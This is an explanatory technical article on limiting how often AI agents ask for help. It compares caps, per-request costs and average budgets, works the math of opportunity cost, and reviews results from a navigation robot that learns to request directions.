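# Fixed help budgets and per-request costs in training agents to ask for help

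## Asking for help and two ways to limit it

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by choosing one action after another. It might steer a robot that fetches a cup, or be a language model that repairs software. Some agents can also choose to ask for help, which may come from a person, a planning program with a map of the building, or a stronger and more expensive AI model. Help usually raises the chance of finishing the task, but it takes somebody's time or money, so whoever trains the agent has to decide how much asking is acceptable. They can limit requests by capping the number allowed in each task, or by subtracting a small amount from the agent's score every time it asks.

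*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated robot that moves through 3D scans of real homes, sees only through its camera, and has no map. In one run, it has to find a towel in the kitchen. Two towels are right in front of it, but they are in a bathroom, so it moves on and ends up in a part of the house it doesn't recognise. It asks for help, and a program with access to the map replies "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". The robot follows the instruction and gets closer to the kitchen, but it is still lost, so it asks again, using its last permitted request. The second instruction brings the right towel into view, and the robot reaches it unaided.

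That run is one *episode*, a single attempt at a task that ends in success, failure or time-out. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. Each use of the ask action is a *request*, and whoever answers is the *helper*. The amount of help per request varies a lot between studies. In the towel example, the agent gets directions for several moves. In other studies it gets a single move, and for a language-model agent a request may be one message to a customer. A limit of five requests is therefore generous in some settings and tight in others.

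Agents learn a policy in two main ways. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions, receives a number called the *reward*, and shifts towards whatever led to more reward in total. In *Just Ask*, for example, Chi, Eric and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated robot +2 for stopping within three metres of its target and −2 for stopping anywhere else. In *imitation learning*, a teacher shows the right action in each situation and the agent learns to copy it, with no reward needed. The teacher is present only during training, while the helper still answers requests afterwards. The towel robot learned both to walk and to ask by imitation.

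### Why free help leads to constant asking

If the helper always knows the best action and asking carries no penalty, the helper's answer is never worse than the agent's own guess and is sometimes better. An agent rewarded only for success then has no reason to rely on its own judgement, and reinforcement learning tends to produce an agent that always asks. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, write that with an optimal expert on call, the agent "will learn to always call for help". They added a penalty for each call to prevent this. Chi and colleagues also penalised each question, but they report that without a further reward for staying close to the route in its instructions, their agent would still ask at every step.

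The argument holds only if help is reliable and asking for it uses up nothing, not even time. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, computed policies for a pursuit game in which asking takes a turn while the target keeps moving. Even with a very good adviser and no cap on requests, their agents asked only about three times in a chase of some 21 steps. Reliability mattered even more. One agent, which treated a random adviser as fairly good, asked about 20 times per chase and scored −14.8, against −10.8 for an agent with no adviser. Another agent, which updated its trust in the adviser as it went along, asked only once every three chases.

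Off-the-shelf language-model agents often have the opposite problem and ask too little. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took programming and database tasks, removed or muddled three to five essential facts in each, and gave the models a tool for asking a simulated human. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models, about 61%. The models solved 86–91% of these tasks when given all the facts, but only 5–39% when they had to decide what to ask. Newer models may well do better. As an explanation, Trinh and colleagues point to the standard benchmarks, which supply complete instructions and reward only the final output, so a lucky guess scores as well as a question.

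This doesn't really conflict with the argument above. An agent can be expected to ask constantly when its training both rewards success and provides a good helper. An agent that has never benefited from asking has no such habit. Anyone who uses this kind of training to get a silent agent to ask questions should expect to need a limit soon afterwards. Trinh and colleagues also see the danger of too many questions, since using an agent that asks its user fifty of them is slower than doing the job by hand.

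### A cap, a cost and an average

A *cap*, or "help budget", is a hard limit on the number of requests in one episode. With a cap of three, a robot can ask for help up to three times. A fourth request gets no answer, and the robot has to carry on alone. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for language-model agents in customer service, which asked 2.84 questions per session when nothing limited them. The paper also had to define which messages count, a question that hardly arises with robots. Clarifications and optional confirmations count towards the cap, but asking a customer to prove their identity doesn't, because it is compulsory.

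A *per-request cost* is an amount that the designer subtracts from the reward each time the agent asks. Say success is worth 1 and each request costs 0.1. An agent that asks three times and succeeds ends with 0.7, and one that never asks and fails ends with 0. The cost forbids nothing, but it makes some requests a bad deal. Chi and colleagues trained their robot at several costs and tested it in buildings it had never seen:

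| Cost per question | Questions per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 1.41 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 49% |

At a cost of 0.5 per request, the robot had almost stopped asking for help. A version that could not ask succeeded 47% of the time, so the robot had lost nearly all the benefit of asking.

An *average budget* limits the mean number of requests over many episodes, so a single episode may exceed it. An average of one request per task over 100 tasks allows 80 tasks with no requests and 20 with five each. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of limit to simulated household chores, where a small language model can ask a better-trained one for help. The method adjusts a per-request cost until the expected number of requests meets the target. At one setting, the model averaged 1.0 request per task and succeeded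 62.5% of the time. It succeeded 30% of the time with no help and 67.5% with help at every step, which took an average of 7.8 requests per task. The test set had only 40 tasks, so the difference in success between one request per task and constant help is two tasks.

In symbols, let S be the task reward in an episode, N the number of requests, and E the average over episodes. The designer then wants a policy that does one of the following:

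- cap: maximise E[S], with N ≤ B in every episode
- per-request cost: maximise E[S − cN]
- average budget: maximise E[S], with E[N] ≤ A

A per-request cost is closely related to a budget on average use. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, describe their fixed penalty as a *Lagrangian relaxation* of such a budget, meaning that they replace the constraint with a penalty on each unit of help. With a suitable penalty, the agent's average use ends up near the budget. No penalty turns a per-request cost into a cap, because a cap has to hold in every episode.

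Some methods combine the two limits. Sowietzki and colleagues penalise each consultation and allow at most four. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) train a household robot that has to find out, for example, which of several cups its user means. They penalise only the questions beyond a set number, which is a softer cap because the robot can exceed it and take the penalty.

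### Who sets the number, and what it buys

A user can set a cap, such as "no more than two questions", without knowing anything about rewards. A per-request cost is harder to specify. Zhang and colleagues define the equivalent quantity as the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of burden. They note that it differs between users and that nobody knows it in advance, so they report task reward and burden separately. In practice, the designer usually picks the cost by guessing what users will tolerate.

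Guessing the right per-request cost is easier when the helper is a paid model, because its bill gives a starting point. Sowietzki and colleagues scale their penalty so that, at the main setting of 0.10, an agent that consults the helper at every opportunity loses roughly a tenth of the value of a solved task. Someone still has to judge what a solved task is worth. An average budget suits a help desk manager who knows how many requests the staff can answer in a day, but someone then has to find the per-request cost that produces that average.

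The limits also differ in what the agent has to know. Software around the agent can enforce a cap by refusing further requests, even if the agent doesn't know about the cap, but to use its requests well the agent needs to know how many remain. Asmar and Kochenderfer add a visible counter to the agent's state, which drops by one with each request until the ask action is no longer available. Nguyen and colleagues feed the remaining number into the network that decides when to ask. Sowietzki and colleagues leave this number out, so their agent obeys its cap of four requests but cannot plan around it.

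When each request has a cost, the agent doesn't need to count its requests. Training builds this cost into the policy, so the agent only has to judge how much a request would help at that moment. The same is true when the designer has converted an average budget into a cost.

A cap guarantees that no episode exceeds a set number of requests. With a cap of three, a thousand episodes will never produce more than three thousand requests. But useful and wasted requests count equally toward the cap, so an agent can use up all three on trivia.

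A cost fixes the rate at which the agent trades success for help. At 0.1 per request and 1 per success, ten requests weigh as much as one success, in every episode and at every step. The number of requests still varies with the difficulty of the task and the quality of the helper. At a cost of 0.1, Chi and colleagues' robot asked 1.25 questions per task in familiar buildings and 1.92 in new ones. When they made the simulated user give wrong directions 40% of the time, the robot kept its success rate at about 72% by asking 4.44 questions per task. Whether that is good behaviour depends on who is answering, because the task gets done but a user who gives poor directions gets more than twice as many questions. A cap of two questions per task would have protected the user but probably lowered the success rate.

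In an extreme case, a cost hardly limits how much the agent relies on help. In *Ask4Help*, Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022) paired a help-requesting policy with a robot that moved at random, and the helper took 99% of the steps despite the cost. Relying on the helper this much was arguably right, since the robot was so useless on its own.

An average budget limits the total number of help requests over the long run, as long as future tasks resemble those the designer tuned it on. It doesn't limit how many requests any one user receives when their robot is struggling.

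Nguyen and colleagues observe that the aim of succeeding conflicts with the aim of making few requests. A cap reduces these to one aim because the user sets the number of requests, which determines the trade-off between success and help. Singh and colleagues prefer a cost because the policy can then learn the trade-off through reinforcement learning, whereas copying human rules about when to ask might not suit the agent. This is an objection to imitation more than to caps. A designer can also use reinforcement learning under a cap, and Asmar and Kochenderfer's planner handles both a cap and a cost in the same framework. The early robot studies tended to pair caps with imitation and costs with reinforcement learning, so a difference in their results may come from the learning method as much as from the type of limit.

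## When asking is worthwhile under each limit

Asking is worthwhile when the *gain from help* is greater than what the agent gives up by asking. The gain from help is the amount by which asking now raises the expected task reward, before subtracting any cost. If a finished task counts as 1 and directions would raise a robot's chance of finishing from 50% to 80%, the gain is 0.3. With a per-request cost, the agent gives up an amount the designer has already chosen. With a cap, it gives up a request it could have used later, and it has to work out how much that request would be worth.

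Both rules are easiest to derive in a simplified task. At each step the agent sees the gain from asking, G, and either asks or continues alone. The gains at different steps are independent, and asking affects only the reward. Navigation breaks these assumptions, but the simple case shows where the two limits differ.

### With a cost, the future cancels out

An agent that asks receives G − c and moves on to the remaining steps. An agent that doesn't ask receives nothing extra and moves on to the same remaining steps. Whatever those steps are worth, they are worth the same either way, so the best rule is:

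ask when G > c

With a per-request cost, the condition for asking doesn't include the number of earlier requests or the number of steps left, so the agent doesn't need to track either.

An average budget leads to the same kind of rule. The problem can be treated as a *constrained Markov decision process*, a model of an agent whose actions change its situation, earn rewards and incur costs. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, define the agent's problem as maximising expected reward while keeping expected costs within set bounds. This version is convenient because expectations add. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the expected total of "reward plus λ times cost" equals the expected reward plus λ times the expected cost. With a negative λ, this is the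 Lagrangian relaxation that Sowietzki and colleagues use, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it.

The size of the penalty is the budget's *shadow price*. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, use shadow prices for language-model assistants that have budgets for interrupting and questioning their users. They caution that when certain mathematical conditions fail, the priced problem yields only a candidate policy, and the designer has to check separately that it stays within the budget.

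### With a cap, a request has an opportunity cost

Now suppose the agent has b requests and t steps left, counting the current step. Let V(b, t) be the best expected total gain from that point on. If the agent asks, it gets G now and V(b − 1, t − 1) from the rest of the episode. If it waits, it gets V(b, t − 1). The future no longer cancels, and the best rule becomes:

ask when G ≥ V(b, t − 1) − V(b − 1, t − 1)

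The right-hand side is the *opportunity cost* of the request, the expected reward lost later because one request fewer remains.

Mathematicians call this the *multi-secretary problem*. An employer interviews candidates one at a time, may hire at most k of them, and must accept or reject each on the spot. Hiring a candidate corresponds to making a request, and the candidate's ability corresponds to the gain from that request. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates* (Zhang, 2026) gives a short proof of the rule above and describes it as well known. *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) shows that the total ability hired so far does not affect the decision, and that only the remaining budget and the remaining steps matter.

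Airlines face the same choice when deciding whether to sell a cheap seat today or hold it for a later customer. *Bellman Error Minimization Via Linear Programming Normalization* (2026) defines the opportunity cost of a sale as the value of the current capacity minus the value of the capacity left after the sale. For a single seat, *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) calls this the bid price. The bid price is higher when more time remains before departure and lower when more seats remain. Similarly, an agent with a long task ahead and few requests left should ask selectively, while one near the end with requests to spare should ask for help with almost anything.

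A capped agent needs to know both b and t. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proves that a policy based only on the current situation isn't sufficient in general when a limit must hold in every episode. Its example has one situation and two actions. Going left earns one point and uses one unit of the budget, and going right ends the episode. With a budget of five, the best plan is to go left five times and then right. But the situation always looks the same, so an agent that doesn't keep count can't tell when to switch. The only such agent sure to obey the limit goes right immediately and earns nothing.

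When software enforces the cap, an agent that doesn't track its remaining requests can't exceed the limit, but it will waste requests. Castellano and colleagues address this by including the remaining budget in the agent's state, as Asmar and Kochenderfer do with their counter. *Saute RL* (2022) does the same and also assigns an infinite cost to overspending, so any policy with a finite expected cost is certain to stay within the limit.

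The agent doesn't always need a visible counter, though. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions with a hard cap on web-style searches. Early in training, the models saw the total, used and remaining searches at each turn. Later they saw only the total, at the start. A model that can read its own earlier searches can in principle work out how many remain, so the information only has to be available in some form.

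### Five steps and two requests

In a small example of the rule, an episode has five steps, the gain at each step is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the cap is two requests.

The calculation runs backwards from the last step. With one step and at least one request left, the agent should simply ask, for an average gain of 0.5. With more steps than requests, there is some threshold τ, equal to the opportunity cost. The agent asks with probability 1 − τ, and when it does, the gain exceeds the threshold by (1 − τ)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives the expected benefit of having the current step available:

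V(b, t) = V(b, t − 1) + (1 − τ)²/2, where τ = V(b, t − 1) − V(b − 1, t − 1)

This is Zhang's recursion applied to evenly spread gains. Take one request and two steps. The request would be worth 0.5 if saved for the last step, so τ is 0.5 and the value is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. With two requests and two steps, the agent asks both times and expects 1.0. With two requests and three steps, the threshold is therefore 1.0 − 0.625 = 0.375, and the value is 1.0 + 0.625²/2 = 1.1953. Carrying on in this way fills the table:

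| Steps left | Value, one request left | Value, two requests left | Threshold, one request left | Threshold, two requests left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6250 | 1.0000 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6953 | 1.1953 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.7417 | 1.3203 | 0.695 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.7751 | 1.4091 | 0.742 | 0.579 |

The agent starts in the bottom row with two requests, so it asks at the first step only if the gain is at least 0.579. If it keeps both requests, the threshold falls to 0.5, then 0.375, then 0, when it has two steps and two requests left and gains nothing by saving one. If it asks at the first step, the threshold at the second step rises to 0.695.

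If the gain at the second step is 0.6, the agent should ask if it still has both requests but not if it has only one left. If it still has both requests and the gain is 0.55, it should ask at the second step but not at the first. An agent that can't see how many requests it has left, or which step it is on, has to treat some of these cases alike.

The expected total gain is 1.409. Using both requests at the first two steps, regardless of the gains, would yield 1.0 on average. An agent with one fixed threshold can reach about 1.342, with the threshold at 0.46. Adjusting the threshold to b and t therefore adds about 5% over the best fixed threshold in this small example.

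The advantage grows in longer tasks. Arlotto and Gurvich compare each rule's total gain with the total available to someone who sees every value before choosing. When gains can take only a finite number of values, they prove that the best adaptive rule falls short of that total by at most a fixed amount, however long the task. Rules that can't react to their own past choices generally fall short by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of steps, because they "tend to be too greedy and run out of budget too soon". For evenly spread gains like those in the example, *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations* (2019) shows that the best rule's shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

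An agent doesn't need the exact table to get most of this benefit. Arlotto and Gurvich's near-optimal policy depends only on the ratio of remaining requests to remaining steps. In this example, a similar, simple rule sets the threshold at 1 − b/t, which is 0.6 at the start. An agent using it earns 1.4075, compared with 1.4091 under the exact rule. The threshold 1 − b/t is also the per-request cost at which an uncapped agent would use b requests on average over t steps. A good capped agent therefore behaves much like an agent whose per-request cost is recalculated after every step.

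The theory long predates the agents. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi, 2019) traces the version with one choice and evenly spread values to Moser in 1956. *A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem* (Derman, Lieberman and Ross, 1972) solved a broader version, in which a manager assigns workers of differing skill to jobs that arrive one by one. If two of five workers have full skill and the other three have none, this becomes the five-step example.

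### Equal averages, different episodes

If each request instead costs 0.6 and there is no cap, the agent asks whenever the gain exceeds 0.6. This happens at 40% of steps, so it makes two requests per episode on average. The gains from these requests lie between 0.6 and 1 and average 0.8. The expected total gain per episode, before subtracting the cost, is therefore 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, compared with 1.409 under the cap.

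Average use is the same, since the capped agent makes exactly two requests in every episode. But the spread is very different:

| Requests in an episode | Cap of two | Cost of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 34.6% |
| 3 | 0% | 23.0% |
| 4 | 0% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 1.0% |

About 32% of episodes use three or more requests, and about a third use none or one.

The difference in gain, 0.191, has two sources. An agent with a cap of two that could see all five gains in advance would pick the largest two, which average 5/6 and 4/6, for a total of 1.5. The capped agent gains 0.091 less than this because it can't see future gains. The remaining 0.1 comes from having to meet the limit in each episode separately. Even with perfect foresight, an agent with a cap of two has to turn down the third-best gain in an episode with three large ones, and it can't use a spare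 request from another episode. Arlotto and Gurvich prove the same ordering in general: a capped agent's expected gain is at most that of a capped agent with perfect foresight, which is at most that of a plan that meets the budget only on average.

In this example, all episodes look alike at the start, though some turn out to contain more large gains. Real tasks also differ in difficulty from the start, which widens the gap between the cost and the cap. Suppose half the episodes are easy, with gains between 0 and 0.5, and half are hard, with gains between 0.5 and 1. Across all episodes, the gains are spread as before. At a cost of 0.6, the agent never asks in easy episodes and asks four times on average in hard ones, so the overall averages stay at two requests and a gain of 1.6. Under a cap of two, the agent gains 0.705 in easy episodes and 1.705 in hard ones, for an average of 1.205. The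 cost's advantage is now 0.395, about twice what it was, because it shifts requests from easy episodes to hard ones, where help is more useful.

Differences due to luck matter less as episodes get longer. In a long episode, large gains come at close to their usual rate, so a fixed allowance is rarely far off. With 50 steps and a cap of 20 requests, an agent choosing with hindsight would gain 15.88, while an agent with a per-request cost of 0.6 would gain 16. Differences in difficulty don't even out, because an agent in a building that is confusing throughout will make more requests as the episode gets longer.

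If every request is worth the same, the flexibility of an average limit adds no reward, as Castellano and colleagues' left-or-right example shows. Under an average limit of five, one optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It earns five points on average, the same as the capped policy, but its use of the budget is unpredictable. One episode in six uses none of the budget, and about a third use six units or more.

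Under a cap of two, the person helping never gets a third request in an episode. Raising the per-request cost only approximates that guarantee, and it gives up much of the gain from asking. To cut the share of five-step episodes with three or more requests from 32% to about 5%, the designer would have to raise the cost to 0.81. The agent would then ask only 0.95 times per episode and gain 0.86, compared with 1.409 under the cap. A cap is therefore the better tool if the harm comes from burdening one person too often. If a large support team answers all the requests and only its total workload matters, the extra 0.191 gained with a per-request cost has almost no downside.

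A designer can also combine the limits, as Sowietzki and colleagues do. The agent should then ask when the gain exceeds the request's cost plus its opportunity cost, which is calculated from future gains minus their own request costs. With a cap of two and a cost of 0.6, the threshold in the five-step example starts at 0.692 and never drops below 0.6, so the agent no longer uses leftover requests on small gains at the end.

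### What the example leaves out

In navigation, help changes where the agent ends up. Directions may put a robot on a clear route, so that it needs no more help, or bring it to a corridor where it has to ask again. With a per-request cost, the agent should then count the later requests too. If asking now changes the expected number of later requests by d, the rule becomes:

ask when the gain exceeds c × (1 + d)

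Suppose each request costs 0.1 and asking now saves half a later request on average. Then d is −0.5, and asking is worthwhile for any gain above 0.05. If asking now instead guarantees a follow-up question that would not otherwise have been asked, d is 1 and the gain must exceed 0.2.

Under a cap, V has to depend on the agent's situation as well as on b and t, and the opportunity cost of asking is the value the spare request would have where help would leave the agent. If directions lead the agent to a clear route, it has little use for further requests, so the threshold for asking falls. In Nguyen and colleagues' work, the towel robot was closer to the kitchen after its first instruction but still lost. Its one remaining request was very valuable there, which would have been a reason not to ask earlier if the first instruction had been any less useful.

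Asking may also take time, as in Asmar and Kochenderfer's pursuit game, where it uses up a turn. The benefit of the help must then make up for the lost turn under either limit.

An early error can spoil every later step, so help at the start can be worth more than the same help later. Suppose the first gain in the example ranges from 0 to 2 and the others still range from 0 to 1. The capped agent's opening threshold stays at 0.579, because it depends only on later gains, but the chance of asking at the first step rises from 42% to 71%. If later gains also shrink to between 0 and 0.5, because less of the task is left to rescue, the opening threshold halves to 0.289. Under a cost of 0.6, the threshold doesn't change, and the agent asks more often at the first step only because more gains exceed it.

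That argument for asking early assumes that mistakes are hard to undo. If the robot can easily retrace its steps, it may do better to try a corridor and ask only if it turns out to be wrong. Tang and colleagues account for this in their comparison by counting the option to ask later as part of the value of staying silent. When the agent can learn by waiting whether it needs help, asking immediately must bring a larger gain to be worthwhile under either limit. Only experiments can show whether trained agents actually ask early or wait.

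Agents also have to estimate the gain, and noisy estimates affect the two limits differently. Suppose the agent can only narrow each gain down to two equally likely values that are 0.5 apart, such as 0.1 and 0.6. Its best estimate is the midpoint, so its estimates range from 0.25 to 0.75 instead of from 0 to 1. Under the cap, the opening threshold falls from 0.579 to 0.539, and the expected total gain falls to 1.205. At a cost of 0.6 per request, fewer estimates exceed the cost, so requests drop from 2 to 1.5 per episode and the expected total gain drops to 1.01. Lowering the cost to 0.55 restores the average of two requests and raises the total gain to 1.3. That is still more than under the cap, but the advantage is half what it was with exact estimates.

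With no information, every estimate is 0.5. The capped agent makes two requests at arbitrary steps and gains 1.0. An agent with a per-request cost of 0.6 never asks, and one with a cost of 0.4 asks at all five steps. A cap therefore makes an agent with poor self-knowledge much easier to manage.

Consistent overconfidence in the helper causes a similar problem. If the agent overestimates every gain by 0.1, a cost of 0.6 works like a cost of 0.5, and requests rise from 2 to 2.5 per episode. Under a cap, the same error raises the agent's estimates of both the current gain and the value of saving the request, so its choices stay the same if it judges future gains with the same bias. Tang and colleagues argue that reliable agents need a *calibrated* estimate of what intervening would add, meaning one that is right on average at each level. This requirement is stricter under a cost than under a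 cap, because the agent compares its estimate with an outside number instead of with its other estimates.

The number of steps left is often uncertain too. A navigation episode ends when the robot arrives, and a customer may hang up. A saved request is worth less if the episode might end before the agent can use it. With one request and two steps left, the threshold is 0.5, but if there is a 50% chance that the last step never happens, the threshold falls to 0.25. The rule for a per-request cost doesn't change. Under a cap, the threshold may not fall steadily over time. Goldenshluger and colleagues describe a problem in which an employer can hire one person from an unknown number of candidates. The best policy can have "islands", which are periods when the employer should accept a good candidate, with periods of refusal between them.

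The example's table has only ten values, but real problems are far larger. *Bellman Error Minimization Via Linear Programming Normalization* describes a firm with ten resources, 100 units of each, and 1,000 time steps, which makes 10²³ combinations, too many to work through backwards. A help-seeking robot has only one resource to ration, but its situation includes everything its camera might show. It can't look up the opportunity cost of a request in a table, so it has to learn an approximation or copy a teacher that already asks at the right times.

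## Training an agent under a cap

Earlier research on imitation learning tried to reduce how often a learner consulted its teacher during training. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues presented a towel-finding robot whose requests were also limited after training. The robot's networks are now old, but anyone who caps an agent's requests still faces the same design decisions.

The robot works in scans of 90 residential buildings, with 61 for training, 11 for development and 18 for the final test. Every task names an object and a room, such as "find a cup in one of the bathrooms". Microsoft's *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning* calls these requests open-ended, meaning they come without turn-by-turn instructions. At each step the robot can turn its camera 30 degrees left, right, up or down, move forward, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within two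 metres of a suitable object.

Each reply from the helper describes the next four moves on the shortest route. A 60-degree turn counts as two moves. If the target is fewer than four moves away, the reply includes "stop", so the robot also learns that it has arrived.

### Setting the number of requests

Longer tasks get more requests. The formula is:

B = T × τ / k

The cap is B = Tτ/k, where T is the number of steps the robot may take, τ is the share of those steps that help should cover, and k is the number of moves in each reply. Nguyen and colleagues set τ to 0.4 and k to 4, and never allowed more than 25 steps, so the longest tasks have a cap of 25 × 0.4 / 4 = 2.5.

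When the request budget isn't a whole number, the program rounds it up or down at random, with the fractional part as the probability of rounding up. A 25-step episode with a budget of 2.5 requests is therefore equally likely to allow two or three. Each request covers four steps, so help covers an average of 2.5 × 4 = 10 of the 25 steps, the intended 40%.

| Steps allowed | B before rounding | Requests allowed |
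|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1 or 2 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 2 or 3 |

The program rounds randomly to make comparisons between helpers fair. If it always rounded down, a 25-step episode would get two four-move replies, covering 32% of its steps. A helper that gave two moves at a time would answer five requests and cover the full 40%, so it would look better partly because it had given more help.

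The formula needs a value for T before the episode starts. In training, the program takes T from the true shortest route. In testing, that would reveal the distance to the target, so the program uses the average route length between the two types of room in the training data, plus a small margin. If the training data have no such pair of rooms, the program sets T to the maximum of 25 steps.

This makes the step limit tight. Even a perfect navigator can run out of steps when the kitchen is much further from the bedroom than usual, so the maximum possible success rate in the results below is under 100%. A robot that wanders for five steps also has little time to recover, which makes good directions more valuable.

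### What happens at each training step

The robot has two networks, one for moving and one for asking, and each has its own teacher. Both teachers can see the map and the robot's position. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The navigation network takes in the camera image and the instruction and gives a tentative probability to each of the six moves.
2. The asking network takes in those probabilities, the image, the navigation network's internal state and the number of requests left. It outputs a probability of asking.
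3. The asking teacher decides whether the robot should ask. During training this decision stands, whatever the asking network preferred.
4. If the teacher chooses to ask and at least one request remains, the program puts the helper's directions in front of the original instruction and lowers the count by one. Otherwise the instruction stays as it was.
5. The navigation network runs a second time and gives its final probabilities. If the robot has just received directions, it makes the navigation teacher's moves until it has completed them. At other times it draws a move from its own probabilities.
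6. The training algorithm adjusts both networks so that the teachers' choices become more likely.

In the fifth step, the teacher makes the moves while directions are in force, so the best move always matches the next one in the directions. If the robot made the moves, it might turn right by mistake when the directions start with a left turn, and the best move would then differ from the next one in the directions. A robot that learned to make the best move anyway might learn to ignore directions altogether. In testing, the robot has to follow the directions itself, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch with training.

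Having to follow the directions on its own seems to have barely affected the robot's success rate. The researchers also trained robots whose helper took over the controls for four moves while the directions were still shown. These robots succeeded 34.6% of the time in new buildings, against 34.5% for a robot that had to follow the words itself. However, the directions came from a program with a tiny vocabulary, and a person's would be harder to follow.

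The fourth step enforces the cap, whatever the networks have learned. The asking network receives the count as a set of 16 numbers, and it learns a set for each possible value. The best rule under a cap depends on both the count and the number of steps left, but the asking network doesn't receive the number of steps left as an input. The navigation network has a memory and could keep a rough count of steps, but the asking network gets this information only indirectly.

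### Five rules for when to ask

The ideal asking teacher would know the gain from help at every point. Computing that is expensive, because it depends on the robot's internal state and on a navigation network that keeps changing during training. Nguyen and colleagues wrote five rules instead. The teacher asks for help if any of these is true:

- The robot is more than eight metres from the shortest route.
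- The robot is "confused", meaning that its tentative probabilities are spread over several moves.
- The robot has stayed in the same place for nine steps.
- The number of requests left is at least the number of steps left.
- The robot is at the target but its most likely next move is forward.

The test for confusion uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. The teacher asks when the entropy is within 1.0 of its maximum. With six moves and natural logarithms, the maximum is about 1.79, so the threshold is about 0.79. A robot split evenly between three moves has an entropy of 1.10 and counts as confused, while one split evenly between two has an entropy of 0.69 and doesn't.

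Only the rule about requests and steps left uses the budget. It matches the simplified theory, where the opportunity cost of a request falls to zero once there are as many requests as steps. But each reply here covers four moves, so the rule takes effect very late. A robot with two requests left starts asking only when it has two steps to go, and by then it can't complete even one set of directions. If the rule instead compared the steps left with the moves the remaining requests could cover, the robot would start asking at eight steps.

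None of the rules makes the teacher more selective as the budget shrinks. A confused robot with one request left gets the same label as a confused robot with three. The asking network receives the number of remaining requests as input, but the labels it learns from hardly depend on that number, so training does little to teach it to save a request for a worse moment. This weakness comes more from the teacher than from imitation, since a teacher with a rough estimate of how useful a request would be later could produce better labels for the same network.

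### What the robot gained from learning to ask

In new buildings, a robot trained and tested without help succeeded in 6.4% of tasks. With the learned asking network, it succeeded in 34.5%, more than robots that used the same help budget at the start (20.0%) or at random steps (25.1%). The network nearly matched the 35.0% success rate achieved when the teacher decided when to ask. The robot's average final distance from the target fell from 11.3 metres without help to 5.7 metres with the learned network.

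Help mattered slightly less in the training buildings, where success rose from 28.4% to 52.1% on tasks the robot hadn't seen.

An experiment in the appendix complicates the case for learning. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the training with only some of the teacher's rules:

| Rules in use | Success, training buildings | Success, new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None (no help) | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| 2 m off route, or about to leave the target | 30.4% | 8.5% |
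| 4 m off route, or about to leave the target | 39.5% | 8.8% |
| 8 m off route, or about to leave the target | 30.7% | 5.6% |
| Confused, stuck, or requests cover the steps left | 51.9% | 35.5% |
| All five | 52.1% | 34.5% |

The three rules about confusion, being stuck and leftover requests reached 35.5% in new buildings without the other two rules. They don't need a map, so after training a robot could apply them directly, without an asking network. The navigation network would still need training, but the decision to ask would take only a few lines of code.

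The one-point lead over the full set probably means little. The published margins of error, about 0.3 points, come from repeating the test with different random seeds, and a second round of training could easily reverse the order. Still, there is no sign that the asking network was worth adding. It was supposed to sense from the camera image that the robot has left the route or is about to walk away from the target, which simple code can't do. Robots that learned only those two rules for asking did barely better than robots with no help.

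Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons: the set of buildings was small, and by the end of training the robot had memorised its tasks and rarely made mistakes. A robot that is rarely lost in training sees almost no examples of when to ask, so it learns not to. Anyone who trains navigation and asking together on the same tasks could have this problem. One remedy would be to train the asking network in buildings that the navigation network hasn't learned, where the robot's mistakes would resemble the ones it will make later.

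The result doesn't prove that learning to ask is pointless, because a network that imitates five rough rules can't be expected to do much better than they do. Confusion is also only an indirect measure of how much help would improve the outcome. A robot may hesitate between two corridors that both lead to the kitchen, or walk confidently in the wrong direction. The experiment does provide a baseline. Under the same cap, a learned asking policy should have to beat a simple check on the agent's own uncertainty before anyone concludes that it has learned when to ask.

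In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021) trained a policy for requesting information about the task and the surroundings. The policy raised a navigation robot's success rate by up to seven times.

### A limit the agent may exceed

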